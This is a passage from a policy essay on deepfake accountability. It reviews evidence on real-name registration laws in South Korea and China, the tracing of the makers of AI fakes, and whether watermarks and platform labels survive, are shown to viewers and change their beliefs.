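One objection is that a label without a name leaves the person responsible free to make another fake clip. A fraudster doesn't care if lenders learn next week that the first one was fake.

Supporters reply that the maker's name may still be found when the label omits it. In the United States, the finance chief can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the platform to hand over its records on the account. If those include an internet address, a second order to the internet provider may produce the subscriber's name. Under two influential decisions, *Dendrite* in New Jersey (2001) and *Doe v. Cahill* in Delaware (2005), the plaintiff must first try to notify the anonymous poster and produce evidence for the claim. This standard protects critics from companies that sue only to learn who they are.

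Since 18 August 2026, European investigators have had a faster route to user data. Under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, judicial authorities in one member country can order a platform in another to hand over the data, normally within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency.

A fake earnings warning also leaves a money trail. Anyone who wanted to profit from the falling share price had to bet on it, usually through a broker, and brokers already have to verify their customers. The police can ask who sold the shares short that morning without help from the cloning service.

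The reply is weaker when someone makes a sexual deepfake of a former partner. That person earns nothing from it, so there is no broker to ask, and the case depends on whatever records the platform and the generator kept. An account opened with a throwaway email address and a VPN, which hides the user's internet address, may not identify anyone. Lawmakers could narrow this gap without requiring identity checks by making providers record, for a fixed period, which account received each identifier. The police could then at least trace the clip to an account, and perhaps to the payment card behind it.

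## Whether real-name rules deter abuse and find abusers

A real-name rule might deter abuse because people expect to be caught, or it might help the police find abusers, and it could do either without the other. Most of the evidence on deterrence comes from South Korea, which required identity checks on its largest websites for five years and then dropped them. The evidence on detection is thinner and consists mainly of individual criminal cases.

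### South Korea's rule

In 2005 a woman refused to clean up after her dog on a South Korean subway train. A witness posted photographs, and within days web users had identified her and were asking for information about her parents. Cho and Kim cite the case in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* as an example of the online harassment that preceded the country's real-name law. Parliament passed the law in January 2007, and identity checks began that July.

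The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2 etc* (2023), an unofficial translation of a 2012 ruling, explains that under the system, anyone who wanted to post on a large public message board first had to prove who they were. Websites mostly paid credit rating agencies to check the user's name against a resident registration number (the national identity number), a mobile phone or a credit card. Users could still post under nicknames. Websites had to keep the identity record while the post stayed up and for six months afterwards, and could be fined up to 30 million won for ignoring an order to comply.

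At first the rule covered portals and video sites with at least 300,000 daily users and news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, and the number of websites covered rose from 37 to 153.

The two biggest portals, Naver and Daum, had started identity checks early, on 1 July 2007, at the government's request. Later that month the Taliban kidnapped 23 Koreans in Afghanistan, and some portal users wrote that the hostages deserved it. *Malicious Internet Warriors Dodge Real-Name System* (Kim, 2007) reported that the ministry in charge took this as a sign that the system wasn't working. The posts were weak evidence, since nobody knew how many there would have been without the checks.

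### Did comments become less abusive?

The regulator's own figures suggest that the share of malicious messages changed very little under South Korea's real-name law. According to The Mary Sue's *South Korean Real Name Policy Proved Ineffective*, the Korea Communications Commission classed 13.9% of the messages it observed in 2007 as malicious, and the share was 0.9 lower in 2008, probably meaning percentage points, which would make it 13.0%. Poynter (2012) describes the change as a 0.9% fall in malicious comments, which would leave the share at about 13.8%. The comparison has no control group, and it would understate any effect if the 2007 count included months after the law began.

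Cho and Kim made a better comparison, using about two million posts written from 2005 to 2010 on a big portal's political forum, where people used nicknames. Software flagged posts that contained any of 34 swear words or 52 slanderous expressions. The researchers compared the 60 days before the law with the 60 days after it, and did the same for the summer of 2006, when no law had changed.

| Posts containing swear words | First 60 days | Next 60 days |
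|---|---|---|
| 2007, with the law starting in between | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| 2006, with no change in the law | 5.95% | 6.68% |

If swearing had risen in 2007 as it did in 2006, it would have reached about 5.9%. The actual rate after the law was more than a third lower than that, and it stayed lower for at least six months. On a newspaper forum that already displayed real names, the rate barely changed (4.66% to 4.71%).

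Slanderous expressions probably fell less than the paper reports. It gives a drop from 31.19% to 22.73%, but the second figure looks like a misprint, because the counts printed beside those percentages imply about 28%. Even a fall to 28% would suggest some effect, since slander had risen in 2006.

These averages would also improve if rude people left the forum or polite people joined it, so Cho and Kim followed individuals. Of 199 users who had sworn in the month before the law, 31.65% swore again in the month after, compared with 30.15% in the equivalent period of 2006. Overall, people who already swore on the forum seem to have continued much as before. Occasional posters became less likely to swear again, while frequent posters became more likely to. Yet the most frequent posters account for most of the improvement in the totals, which is hard to explain unless the people posting had changed.

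This is also a flawed test of registration, because most large Korean websites were already checking new members' identities before the law, and existing members didn't have to do anything further. The websites already knew who many users were, so for those users the law changed only how much they thought about being identified.

Other Korean studies are less favourable to the rule. *An empirical analysis of the effect of the real-name system* (Woo, Na and Choi, 2010) compared posts on a community portal before and after the law. Abuse did not fall in posts, and it fell in replies only when the original post was already abusive. People also wrote less, deleted more of what they had written, and posted from fewer internet addresses. According to Cho and Kim, the study covered only ten days on either side of the law. The forum Cho and Kim studied had fewer posts in the first three weeks but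 many more over six months, as political events came to dominate.

By April 2012 the government had announced that it would repeal the rule, and some news sites had already stopped checking. *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) compares 13,219 political comments posted on 26 sites during an election campaign. On the five sites that still verified users, 18.1% of comments contained swearing or name-calling, against 11.5% on the others. This is hard to reconcile with verification being a strong deterrent. I wouldn't conclude that it makes people ruder, though, because Cho and Kwon assumed that sites had kept or dropped the checks more or less at random, and just 71 people wrote nearly half the comments on the verifying sites.

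The same study found less abuse from people who commented through a social media account (10.7%) than from everyone else (17.0%). Other readers could click through to the profiles of people who used these accounts. People chose how to log in, so the difference may partly reflect differences between the two groups, but it suggests that commenters may worry more about what other readers think of them than about a record on the website's server. Naver later tried something similar by making each user's past comments public. Lee and Bang (2021), in *Effects of Comment History Disclosure on Portal News Comments*, found that comments became longer but no better.

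### The 2011 theft and the 2012 ruling

On 26 July 2011 hackers broke into the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. SK Communications, which ran both, estimated that the hackers had taken some of the personal information of 35 million members, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Hackers get personal information on 35 million South Korean users*. South Korea had about 50 million people. The stolen data included names, passwords, email addresses and national identity numbers, the Associated Press reported in *SKorea* (2011).

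Cooper, a lawyer, argued in the commentary *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users* that the real-name law had made the breach worse. The law is probably only partly to blame, because websites had collected identity numbers before it required them to, but it gave them a legal reason to continue. The theft also undermined the identity checks, since anyone with a stolen name and matching number could pass as someone else. By August, the government planned to abolish the rule, according to Index on Censorship's *South Korea plans to scrap real name system* (2011).

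South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the country's real-name law on 23 August 2012. The law had been challenged by an online newspaper and by three people who had been unable to comment anonymously on YouTube and two Korean news sites.

The judges accepted that the law had a legitimate aim and that identity checks were a suitable way to pursue it, but they objected that other means would be enough. Investigators could trace internet addresses, websites could remove illegal posts, and victims could sue. Abusers can avoid being traced by using another person's computer, but the court reasoned that they could also get around identity checks by using another person's name and identity number.

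The court also found the rule too broad. It applied all year to almost every major site, whatever people were writing about, and websites had to keep the identity record for as long as a post stayed up, possibly forever. The court wrote that the law "treats citizens as if they are all potential wrongdoers". Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a resident registration number often couldn't post at all.

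The judges saw little benefit to weigh against the rule's harms. Users could move to foreign sites or to social networks, which the rule didn't cover, and research submitted by the regulator itself showed no significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts. Cho and Kim's results suggest that this view was a little too harsh, at least for swearing on one forum. But a modest fall in swearing probably wouldn't have saved the law, because the court found so much else wrong with it.

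The Constitutional Court of Korea later reviewed two narrower rules. Its *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021) struck down identity checks on people posting about parties or candidates on news sites, even though the checks applied only during campaigns. Its *Case on Identity Verification System on Message Boards of Public Institutions* (2022) upheld checks on public bodies' own message boards.

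### Real names and locations on Chinese microblogs

Research on real-name rules in China has paid more attention to self-censorship than to abuse. Beijing's city government told microblog companies to verify their users' real names by March 2012. Fu, Chan and Chau (2013) studied Sina Weibo users with more than a thousand followers and found signs that the policy had stopped some of them from writing about social and political subjects, but they did not measure abuse. Sina told investors that spring that it had not managed to verify everyone, so the study may show the effect of announcing a real-name rule more than the effect of enforcing it.

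In April 2022 Weibo began showing each user's province, or country if they were abroad, based on their internet address. This is closer to labelling than to registration, because it tells readers a little about the author without naming them. Yang and Xu (2025) tracked comments on 165 leading government and media accounts before and after the change. Users overseas, the apparent target, did not comment less. Users in China commented much less on local issues in other provinces, and critical comments fell most. Replies insulting people for where they came from increased.

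### From comment sections to AI tools

Under China's duty on AI providers, as under the old Korean rule, the company learns the user's identity but the public doesn't. If that had little effect on people who lost their temper in comment sections, there is some reason to doubt that it would do much to deter fraudsters.

The comparison has limits. The site where an insult appears verifies the commenter, but a person who clones a voice does so in private and may post the clip elsewhere. Swearing is often impulsive, whereas the fake earnings call took planning. Someone who plans can weigh the risk of being caught, which might make the threat of identification more effective, but can also look for a service that doesn't check identity. A teenager who makes a sexual image of a classmate on impulse may be more like the Korean commenters.

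Real-name rules may harm ordinary users more with AI chatbots than with public comments, because people ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces that they would never mention publicly. None of the Korean or Chinese studies measured whether people stop asking such questions once a company knows their name.

A provider could test whether identity checks deter abuse by requiring them for a randomly chosen group of new users. It would then compare how often that group and the rest tried to make harmful content, including requests its filters refused, and how often they asked about sensitive but lawful subjects. It would also need to count the people who gave up at the check, because abusers who move to a competitor have not been deterred. Companies' existing checks can't answer the question, since Anthropic, for example, has mostly checked accounts that already looked suspicious.

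### What identified the makers of AI fakes

China's best-publicised early case involved a service that Chinese registration rules didn't cover. In April 2023 police in Gansu province found that more than 20 accounts on Baidu's blogging platform had posted an article about a train crash that had supposedly killed nine people. Through those accounts they found a man surnamed Hong, who had used ChatGPT to write the story. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so the police had no Chinese AI provider to ask. Published reports on Xu's invented gambling story don't show whether the police used records from the AI app or from the platforms.

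Two well-known voice-cloning cases in the United States depended on records other than AI users' registered identities. In one, shortly before New Hampshire's January 2024 primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a fake Joe Biden voice urged them not to vote. Investigators traced the call through the phone companies that carried it. A magician, Paul Carpenter, then told reporters that the political consultant Steve Kramer had paid him $150 to make the recording, and produced messages and payment records. Kramer admitted commissioning it. Even a perfect identity check at the voice-cloning company would have led investigators to Carpenter before Kramer.

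That same month, a recording of a Maryland headteacher apparently making racist remarks spread online. Police began with the email account that first sent it. Records from Google led them to the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, partly through a phone number linked to the account, and the school's network logs showed he had been using AI tools. The phone number given at registration did help police in this case, but the email company had no legal duty to verify his identity.

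Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 shows how customer records can lead investigators to the wrong person. The group used stolen customer credentials to get into Microsoft's AI service, bypassed its safeguards and resold the access. Buyers used it to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. The accounts belonged to paying customers who had done nothing wrong. Microsoft named four alleged developers in February 2025, after a court let it seize a website the group relied on and members began blaming one another online.

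Real-name registration has helped authorities find people. One of the best-known examples is the Korean blogger who wrote gloomy economic forecasts as "Minerva". Prosecutors obtained his details from Daum and had him arrested in January 2009 for spreading false information, but a court acquitted him that April. *Real Names and Responsible Speech*, a comparison of South Korea, China and Facebook, discusses the case and treats real-name policies partly as a way for ruling parties to silence criticism. The Minerva case fits that description.

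These cases are a poor sample because they all made the news and ended with someone being identified, and the American ones come from a country with no general real-name rule. Chinese police may also routinely use AI providers' identity records without saying so. Still, the public record of the AI cases does not show that an AI provider's identity check led investigators to anyone.

### The chance of tracing a clip

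Suppose the police have only the finance chief's cloned clip and try to trace it to a name through the AI provider. All four steps in the table must succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the four shares, each taken among the clips that passed the earlier steps. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates.

| Step | Careless user | Determined fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Made on a service that registers users | 90% | 30% |
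| Identifier still attached | 80% | 10% |
| Log still kept | 95% | 90% |
| Account is truly the maker's | 95% | 40% |
| **Chance of tracing** | **65%** | **1%** |

Raising a share to 100% divides the result by that share's old value, so raising the smallest share to 100% helps most. In the fraudster's case, the smallest share is the identifier's survival rate. If the identifier always survived, the chance would rise from about 1% to 11%. It would rise only to 3.6% if every clip were made on a registering service, to 2.7% if identity checks were perfect, and to 1.2% if logs were perfect.

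A stricter identity check can also fail to improve tracing if it drives fraudsters to services that don't check. Suppose a passport requirement doubles the share of accounts that truly belong to the maker, from 40% to 80%, but halves the share of fraudsters using services that check identity, from 30% to 15%. If nothing else changes, the chance of tracing a fraudster stays at 1%.

When a clip has no identifier, the police can ask the likely providers to search their records for the clip itself, which works if those companies keep fingerprints of their output. If that search found the right company for 30% of such clips, the second share would rise from 10% to 37%, and the fraudster's chance of being traced would rise to about 4%. In this example, a duty to keep fingerprints would therefore do more to help the police trace the fraudster than a perfect identity check. The police can also start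 from the account that posted the clip, as they did in Gansu, though a fraudster careful enough to strip the identifier has probably been careful with that account too.

Real figures for these shares would come from investigations, including the ones that failed. For each clip, the police would record whether an identifier survived, which company they asked, whether it had a log, and whether the account holder turned out to be the maker. They would also record which evidence first led them to a name, and whether they could have found that name without the identity record. China's Ministry of Public Security is probably best placed to collect this data.

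## Whether labels survive, are seen and change beliefs

A label can warn a lender about the finance chief's clip only if the cloning service adds a mark, the mark reaches the platform intact, and the platform shows it. The lender then has to notice the label and believe it. The main audits used images and video, so they are only a rough guide to voice recordings.

### Whether generators add a mark

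Before the EU's marking duty began, most image generators left their output unmarked. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used generators. They made at least two images with each, one from a neutral prompt ("A PhD student") and one from a prompt that openly asked for a deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then checked the files for metadata and watermarks.

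Nineteen of the 50 systems (38%) added a machine-readable mark, though five of those did so only in some images. Nine put a visible mark on the picture, but five of the nine let users remove it, for example by paying for a subscription. The other four (8% of the 50) offered no such option.

Large companies marked their images much more often than small ones. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models did so, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems. Many of the smaller apps used models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which offer a watermark with their models, but the researchers often couldn't find it in the apps' output. Anyone who wanted an unmarked image could therefore get one from an ordinary app.

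A newer test, *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), dates from 21 September 2026, seven weeks after the EU duties began. It found machine-readable signals in 15 of 17 images and videos made with ten popular tools. The other two came from Luma and had only a visible watermark. This share is much higher than the earlier 38%, but the ten tools were mostly from well-known companies, and most such companies were already marking their output in 2025. The test therefore provides little evidence about the small apps.

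A mark is also of limited use if nobody outside the company can read it. In August 2026 Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors at 13 companies that make generative AI tools. Seven didn't appear to have one. Only one of the detectors they found recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

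*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), a paper on text watermarks, points out that Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires neither a shared test of how well the marks work nor an independent audit. Outsiders mostly have to rely on companies' own claims.

### What platforms do with the mark

Ordinary handling, such as compressing or resizing a file, can destroy a mark. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested openly available watermarks and fingerprints on altered copies of the same files. Together, the two methods recognised 69% of the altered images.

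Kazempourradi and colleagues also found that the standard detectors for one family of watermarks, TrustMark, reported a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of images that had none. They recommend looking instead for the particular code that a provider is known to embed. They set that test so that a false match with any one code should happen at most once in a million tries.

Several tests have examined whether platforms turn surviving marks into labels. In 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight large platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that it was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open, and all eight stripped the digital marker from the file. Indicator ran two larger tests, in October 2025 and March 2026, before the September 2026 study.

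| Test | What the testers posted | What the platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, 2025 | An AI video on eight platforms | 1 of 8 |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos on five platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads on four platforms | 36 (61%) |

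Labelling rates are trending upwards, though each test used different tools and platforms. Instagram labelled 15 of Indicator's 105 images in March and 14 of the 17 files in September, a rise too large to put down to chance. But the September testers used a wider range of generators, which may explain part of the rise.

The September results also show platforms missing marks they should be able to read. TikTok says it uses C2PA metadata to find AI content, but it labelled none of the OpenAI or Runway files, which all carried that metadata. YouTube and Instagram each labelled a Luma file that had no machine-readable mark, so they must have some other way of spotting AI content.

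Two of the tools, Kling AI and HappyHorse, wrote China's AIGC string into their files. The four platforms labelled 4 of the 11 uploads that contained it, compared with 32 of the other 48. The string seems to be much less useful outside the Chinese platforms that have to read it.

Viewers may not see a label even when a platform adds one. YouTube and Instagram put some labels only in the post's description, one or two clicks away. In a collection of 10,722 real posts, 60% of Instagram's labels and 82% of YouTube's were visible without clicking, as were all of TikTok's and X's.

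The same researchers also searched users' posts on subjects such as war, police and Trump, and checked 400 of them by hand for deepfakes, as the EU's guidelines define them. They found 43, of which only 14 (33%) had a platform label. With so few deepfakes, the true labelled share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The reviewers could count only the fakes they recognised, so the most convincing ones are probably missing from the count.

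The gap between 61% of test uploads and 33% of real deepfakes is roughly what one would expect if some people remove marks or choose tools that don't add them. The testers also uploaded files straight from the generator, while a real deepfake may first have passed through an editing app, a messaging service or another platform. When the testers downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could read. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file.

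China's published enforcement figures don't give a comparable rate, because the campaign totals combine missing labels with fraud, impersonation and vulgar content. The regulator's action against Jianying and Jimeng AI shows that even large services were breaking the labelling rules months after they took effect. To show how well the rules work, the regulator would have to publish how many posts in a random sample of AI-generated posts had a label.

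### Labels on images

Most experiments find that a label makes people somewhat less likely to believe an AI-generated image. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans a social media post with a misleading AI image, with or without a label. After a short unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's claim. Labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first of two experiments and 0.25 in the second. An effect of that size would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of belief to about the 40th.

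The label's effect depended on its wording. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, while "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. The "AI-generated" label also barely changed whether people said they would share or like the post. The EU, China and California require this weaker kind of label, which states how the content was made. A platform can add "manipulated" or "false" only after somebody has judged the content.

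*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) similarly found that an "AI-generated" label lowered a headline's perceived accuracy by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a label marking the headline as false. The AI label also lowered the perceived accuracy of true headlines and of headlines written by people.

Labelling some images can also change what people think of unlabelled ones. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half of them AI-generated. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, and a third group saw no labels. Labels reduced people's belief that the event in a labelled image had happened by about 0.27 standard deviations. They also made unlabelled images more credible, but the effect was only about a fifth as large.

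On those figures, five unlabelled fakes would together gain as much credibility as one labelled fake lost. If platforms label a third of deepfakes, there are two unlabelled fakes for every labelled one, so labels would reduce belief in fakes overall. If they label fewer than one in six, labels would slightly increase it. This assumes that the gain for unlabelled images stays the same however many labels people see, which the experiment didn't test. Genuine photographs may also gain credibility, which is a benefit.

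*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found the same spillover in two experiments with 11,044 people. Labels also made people less willing to believe and share posts whose claims were true. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,354 people that varied both the truth of the claim and the origin of the picture. Labels helped people reject false claims that came with AI images, but made them more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images. An example of the second kind is a real photograph of a flood with the wrong town in the caption, which would have no AI label to warn people.

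### Labels on arguments and confessions

Labels seem to have much less effect on written arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written it, told another that a human expert had, and told the third nothing.

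The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but the label made no significant difference to their support. The results are compatible with the label reducing support by up to about 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the messages' effect. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a study of 3,861 people in the UK, found that a label made an article seem less accurate but didn't change support for the policy it discussed.

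This is less worrying than it sounds. A good argument for paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it, so a reader who ignores the label may be reasonable. The finance chief's clip is different because it contains no argument. It gives lenders a reason to believe the company can't repay its loan only if the finance chief really said so. If they believe the label, the clip should therefore lose nearly all its influence.

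In practice, a warning label may not stop a deepfake from influencing the people who watch it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three experiments. In the second, 275 Americans watched what looked like a secret recording of a fictional official, John Carter, admitting that he had taken a bribe. Some of those shown the deepfake confession read a warning beforehand that the video was a deepfake. A control group watched a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

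| What participants saw | Average guilt rating | Called Carter guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Confession drowned out | −0.29 | 10.4% |

The warning removed about 63% of the video's effect on the ratings. Among people who had read a warning and agreed that the video was fake, nearly 45% still relied on it to call Carter guilty. When the researchers falsely told people that a genuine recording was a deepfake, the share who found Carter guilty because of it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. A real finance chief who had said something damaging could exploit this by claiming that the recording was AI-generated.

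The main weakness of these experiments is that John Carter is fictional. Participants could reasonably think that he took the bribe in the story, whatever the warning said about the video, and Clark and Lewandowsky accept that this could explain part of the result. In a larger study that partly addresses this problem, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) gave 1,250 people in the UK a written account of a hit-and-run crash. Most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a local politician, who was also fictional. Even though participants had other information about the case, the warning again reduced the video's effect without removing it.

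Unlike the participants, lenders can also phone the finance chief, and they have a good reason to because they have money at stake. If a label prompts that call, it doesn't need to change their beliefs by itself.

### How many viewers a label informs

The share of viewers a label informs is the product of the shares that get through each step, as with the chance of tracing a clip. The first column below covers someone who posts a clip straight from a popular tool, and the second covers someone who tries to avoid marks. The figures are illustrative, though some are based on the September 2026 tests.

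| Step | Posted straight from the tool | Posted by someone avoiding marks |
|---|---|---|
| The generator adds a mark | 90% | 60% |
| The mark survives until the clip reaches the platform | 95% | 20% |
| The platform displays a label that viewers can see at once | 55% | 55% |
| The viewer notices it | 50% | 50% |
| **Viewers informed** | **24%** | **3%** |

The 90% is close to the share of files that carried a machine-readable signal (15 of 17). The 55% multiplies two results: the platforms labelled 34 of the 52 uploads with such a signal (65%), and on average about 85% of the four platforms' labels were visible without a click. The other figures are guesses, and the one for noticing is the least certain. Experiments put the label in front of people who are paid to pay attention, so they are weak evidence of whether someone scrolling through a feed would notice it.

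If platforms prominently labelled every marked clip they received, the share of viewers informed by labels would rise from 24% to 43% for clips from people who don't try to avoid marks, but only from 3% to 6% for clips from people who do. Ensuring that every mark survived would help more with people who avoid marks, because labels would then inform about 17% of their viewers.

Informed viewers may still be partly influenced. If a label removes 63% of a clip's influence on them, as in the John Carter experiment, the labels in the first column would cut the clip's total influence by about 15%, and those in the second by about 2%. These figures may be too high for a clip that does its harm within hours, because the September testers checked for labels 24 hours after uploading.

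### Who else uses the mark

A label that leaves most viewers' beliefs unchanged can't do much to protect the finance chief. But accountability in Bovens's sense doesn't depend on convincing the public, and a court or a journalist can still use a mark that names the company. Gallegos and colleagues likewise note that labels may still help people choose what to read or limit the spread of AI content.

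Labels work better for professional checkers, who skip the two steps at which many viewers drop out. A journalist who looks for a mark doesn't need the platform to display it. In the example, this raises the chance of learning where a clip came from to 86% if an ordinary poster shared it and 12% if the poster was avoiding marks. These figures assume that the journalist has the file as it was before the platform processed it, because a copy from the platform may have lost its marks.

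Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity work at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes keep it for internal purposes. Platforms may also act against AI content without labelling it. Of the moderation decisions that Instagram reported under EU law between January 2025 and September 2026, 9.31% concerned synthetic media, and it nearly always removed that content or showed it to fewer people. The reports don't show how often a mark such as C2PA data led to the decision.

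This is useful for limiting harm, but it fits poorly with one reason for public labels, which is that everyone sees the same information. If the platform reads the mark, hides it and deletes it from the file, only the platform knows what the mark contained.

Researchers have less need for a visible label when the file keeps its mark. In the September 2026 study, the researchers knew which uploads the platforms should have recognised because they had read the marks beforehand. Without marks, the study's reviewers had to judge real posts by eye, and their first, independent judgements on whether a post was a deepfake agreed about 84% of the time.

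Courts need more than a positive result from a detector. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) proposes standards for using marks as evidence, and argues that providers must be able to show that their marks last and that an independent party can verify them. But *Watermarks Without Verification* points out that Article 50 doesn't require an independent audit. A defence lawyer could easily discredit a detector that finds watermarks in 6% of unmarked images. A match with the cloning company's own code would be much stronger evidence, especially if the company had published its error rates. It would link the finance chief's clip to the company's system, though not to a customer.

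## Surveillance, leaked records and ways to collect less

The cloning company can link the finance chief's clip to a customer only if it has kept records. It can't tell in advance which customer the police will ask about, so it has to keep records on every customer. A general-purpose chatbot's records may include everything a person has asked, and registration attaches the person's legal name to them.

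### What a prompt reveals

Many prompts are closer to talking to oneself than to writing a public post. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That summer its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that people tell ChatGPT the most personal things in their lives without the legal privilege that protects what they tell a doctor or a lawyer.

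Civil-liberties groups argue that tying prompts to a legal identity exposes private thought as well as speech. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, states may restrict expression on strict conditions but may not interfere with the opinions people hold. In 2015 David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, argued that people now hold opinions digitally, in saved files and search histories, so monitoring those records can interfere with their opinions. His argument also fits records of the half-formed questions people ask chatbots.

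Kaye concluded that states should not require people to identify themselves before using online services or to register their SIM cards. China requires both. The UN Human Rights Council affirmed the importance of anonymity in a 2021 resolution. *China's Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025), a joint analysis by the human rights groups CHRD and ARTICLE 19, cites that resolution against China's rules. Neither Kaye's report nor the resolution binds any government, and China has not ratified the covenant.

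American courts have protected unsigned leaflets, as in *McIntyre*, but writing a private prompt is closer to reading than to publishing, so the best precedent may be *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Congress had told the Post Office to hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck down the law, even though anyone could still get the material, because people would hesitate to ask an official for it. Someone who must show a passport before asking a chatbot about an extremist movement has a similar reason to hesitate. The precedent would apply to a law that required the passport, but not to a company that chose to ask for it.

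The Court has been more tolerant of age checks. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law that requires websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority held that the law burdened adults only incidentally, since the state may keep such material from children. The three dissenting justices wanted a stricter test. The ruling helps laws aimed at sexual chatbots much more than a law covering all chatbots, because children have a right to most of what an ordinary chatbot can tell them. Two months later the Court let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media while a challenge continued, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

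Supporters of registration can reply that chatbot users are hardly anonymous now. Providers often have a user's email address, internet address and payment card details, which are enough to find most people. But investigators now have to work to find one person they already suspect, whereas a register would give them everyone's name at once.

### What police can ask for

Under OpenAI's policy, police need a warrant to get what users typed, but only a subpoena, which often needs no judge, to get account details. A verified legal name would be one of those account details.

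Investigators can also start from a prompt and look for the person who typed it. In October 2025 Forbes reported that US Homeland Security agents seeking the administrator of a child abuse site had learned what the suspect had typed into ChatGPT, and had obtained a warrant to get the user's identity from OpenAI. They seem not to have needed OpenAI's answer, because the suspect had already revealed enough to an undercover agent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation has urged chatbot companies to insist on warrants and to fight orders for many users' data at once.

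A company also can't always keep its promise to delete conversations. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had erased. The order applied to users who had nothing to do with the case, and it covered new conversations until that September.

### China's national online identity service

China's government presents its online identity service as a way to protect people's privacy without giving up real names. The service's legal basis, the Measures for the National Online Identity Authentication Public Service, took effect on 15 July 2025.

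According to a guide for students at China University of Petroleum, a student enrols by downloading the state's app and holding an identity card against the phone, which reads the chip. The app scans the student's face and compares it with the card. The student then confirms a phone number registered in their own name and chooses an eight-digit password.

The state service issues each person a *wanghao*, a string of letters and digits that doesn't reveal their identity, and a *wangzheng*, a certificate that carries it. Someone signing up for a chatbot can present the certificate instead of a phone number or identity card. The chatbot company asks the state service to check the certificate, and the service normally sends back only the result. Because the Deep Synthesis Provisions allow this method, a Chinese AI company can meet its real-name duty without learning its users' names.

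The state keeps the link between number and person, so if the police want to know who typed a prompt, the company can give them the account's number and the Ministry of Public Security can look up the name. Under the older method, the police would have asked the phone company. The new service protects people mainly from the AI company and anyone who hacks it, and does little to protect them from the police.

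The ministry may also learn from each check that a particular person is using a particular service. Article 9 of the Measures forbids using the data for anything except identity checks unless the person consents or other laws allow it. CHRD and ARTICLE 19 go further, saying that enrolling gives the government access to a person's "entire digital trail". The Measures don't send anyone's posts or prompts to the ministry, but other Chinese laws require companies to hand over such records, and a shared identifier would make them easier to link.

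Enrolment is voluntary on paper. Caixin Global (2025) reports that the public sent in more than 17,000 suggestions on the draft, many about keeping the service voluntary. The final text requires government departments to keep other ways of proving identity and platforms to treat users who don't enrol equally. The ministry's cybersecurity bureau counted 40 million people enrolled by July 2026, up from about 6 million in May 2025 but still under 4% of China's internet users. The bureau also counted 280 million checks, about seven per enrolled person, so even enrolled users seem to need the certificate only occasionally.

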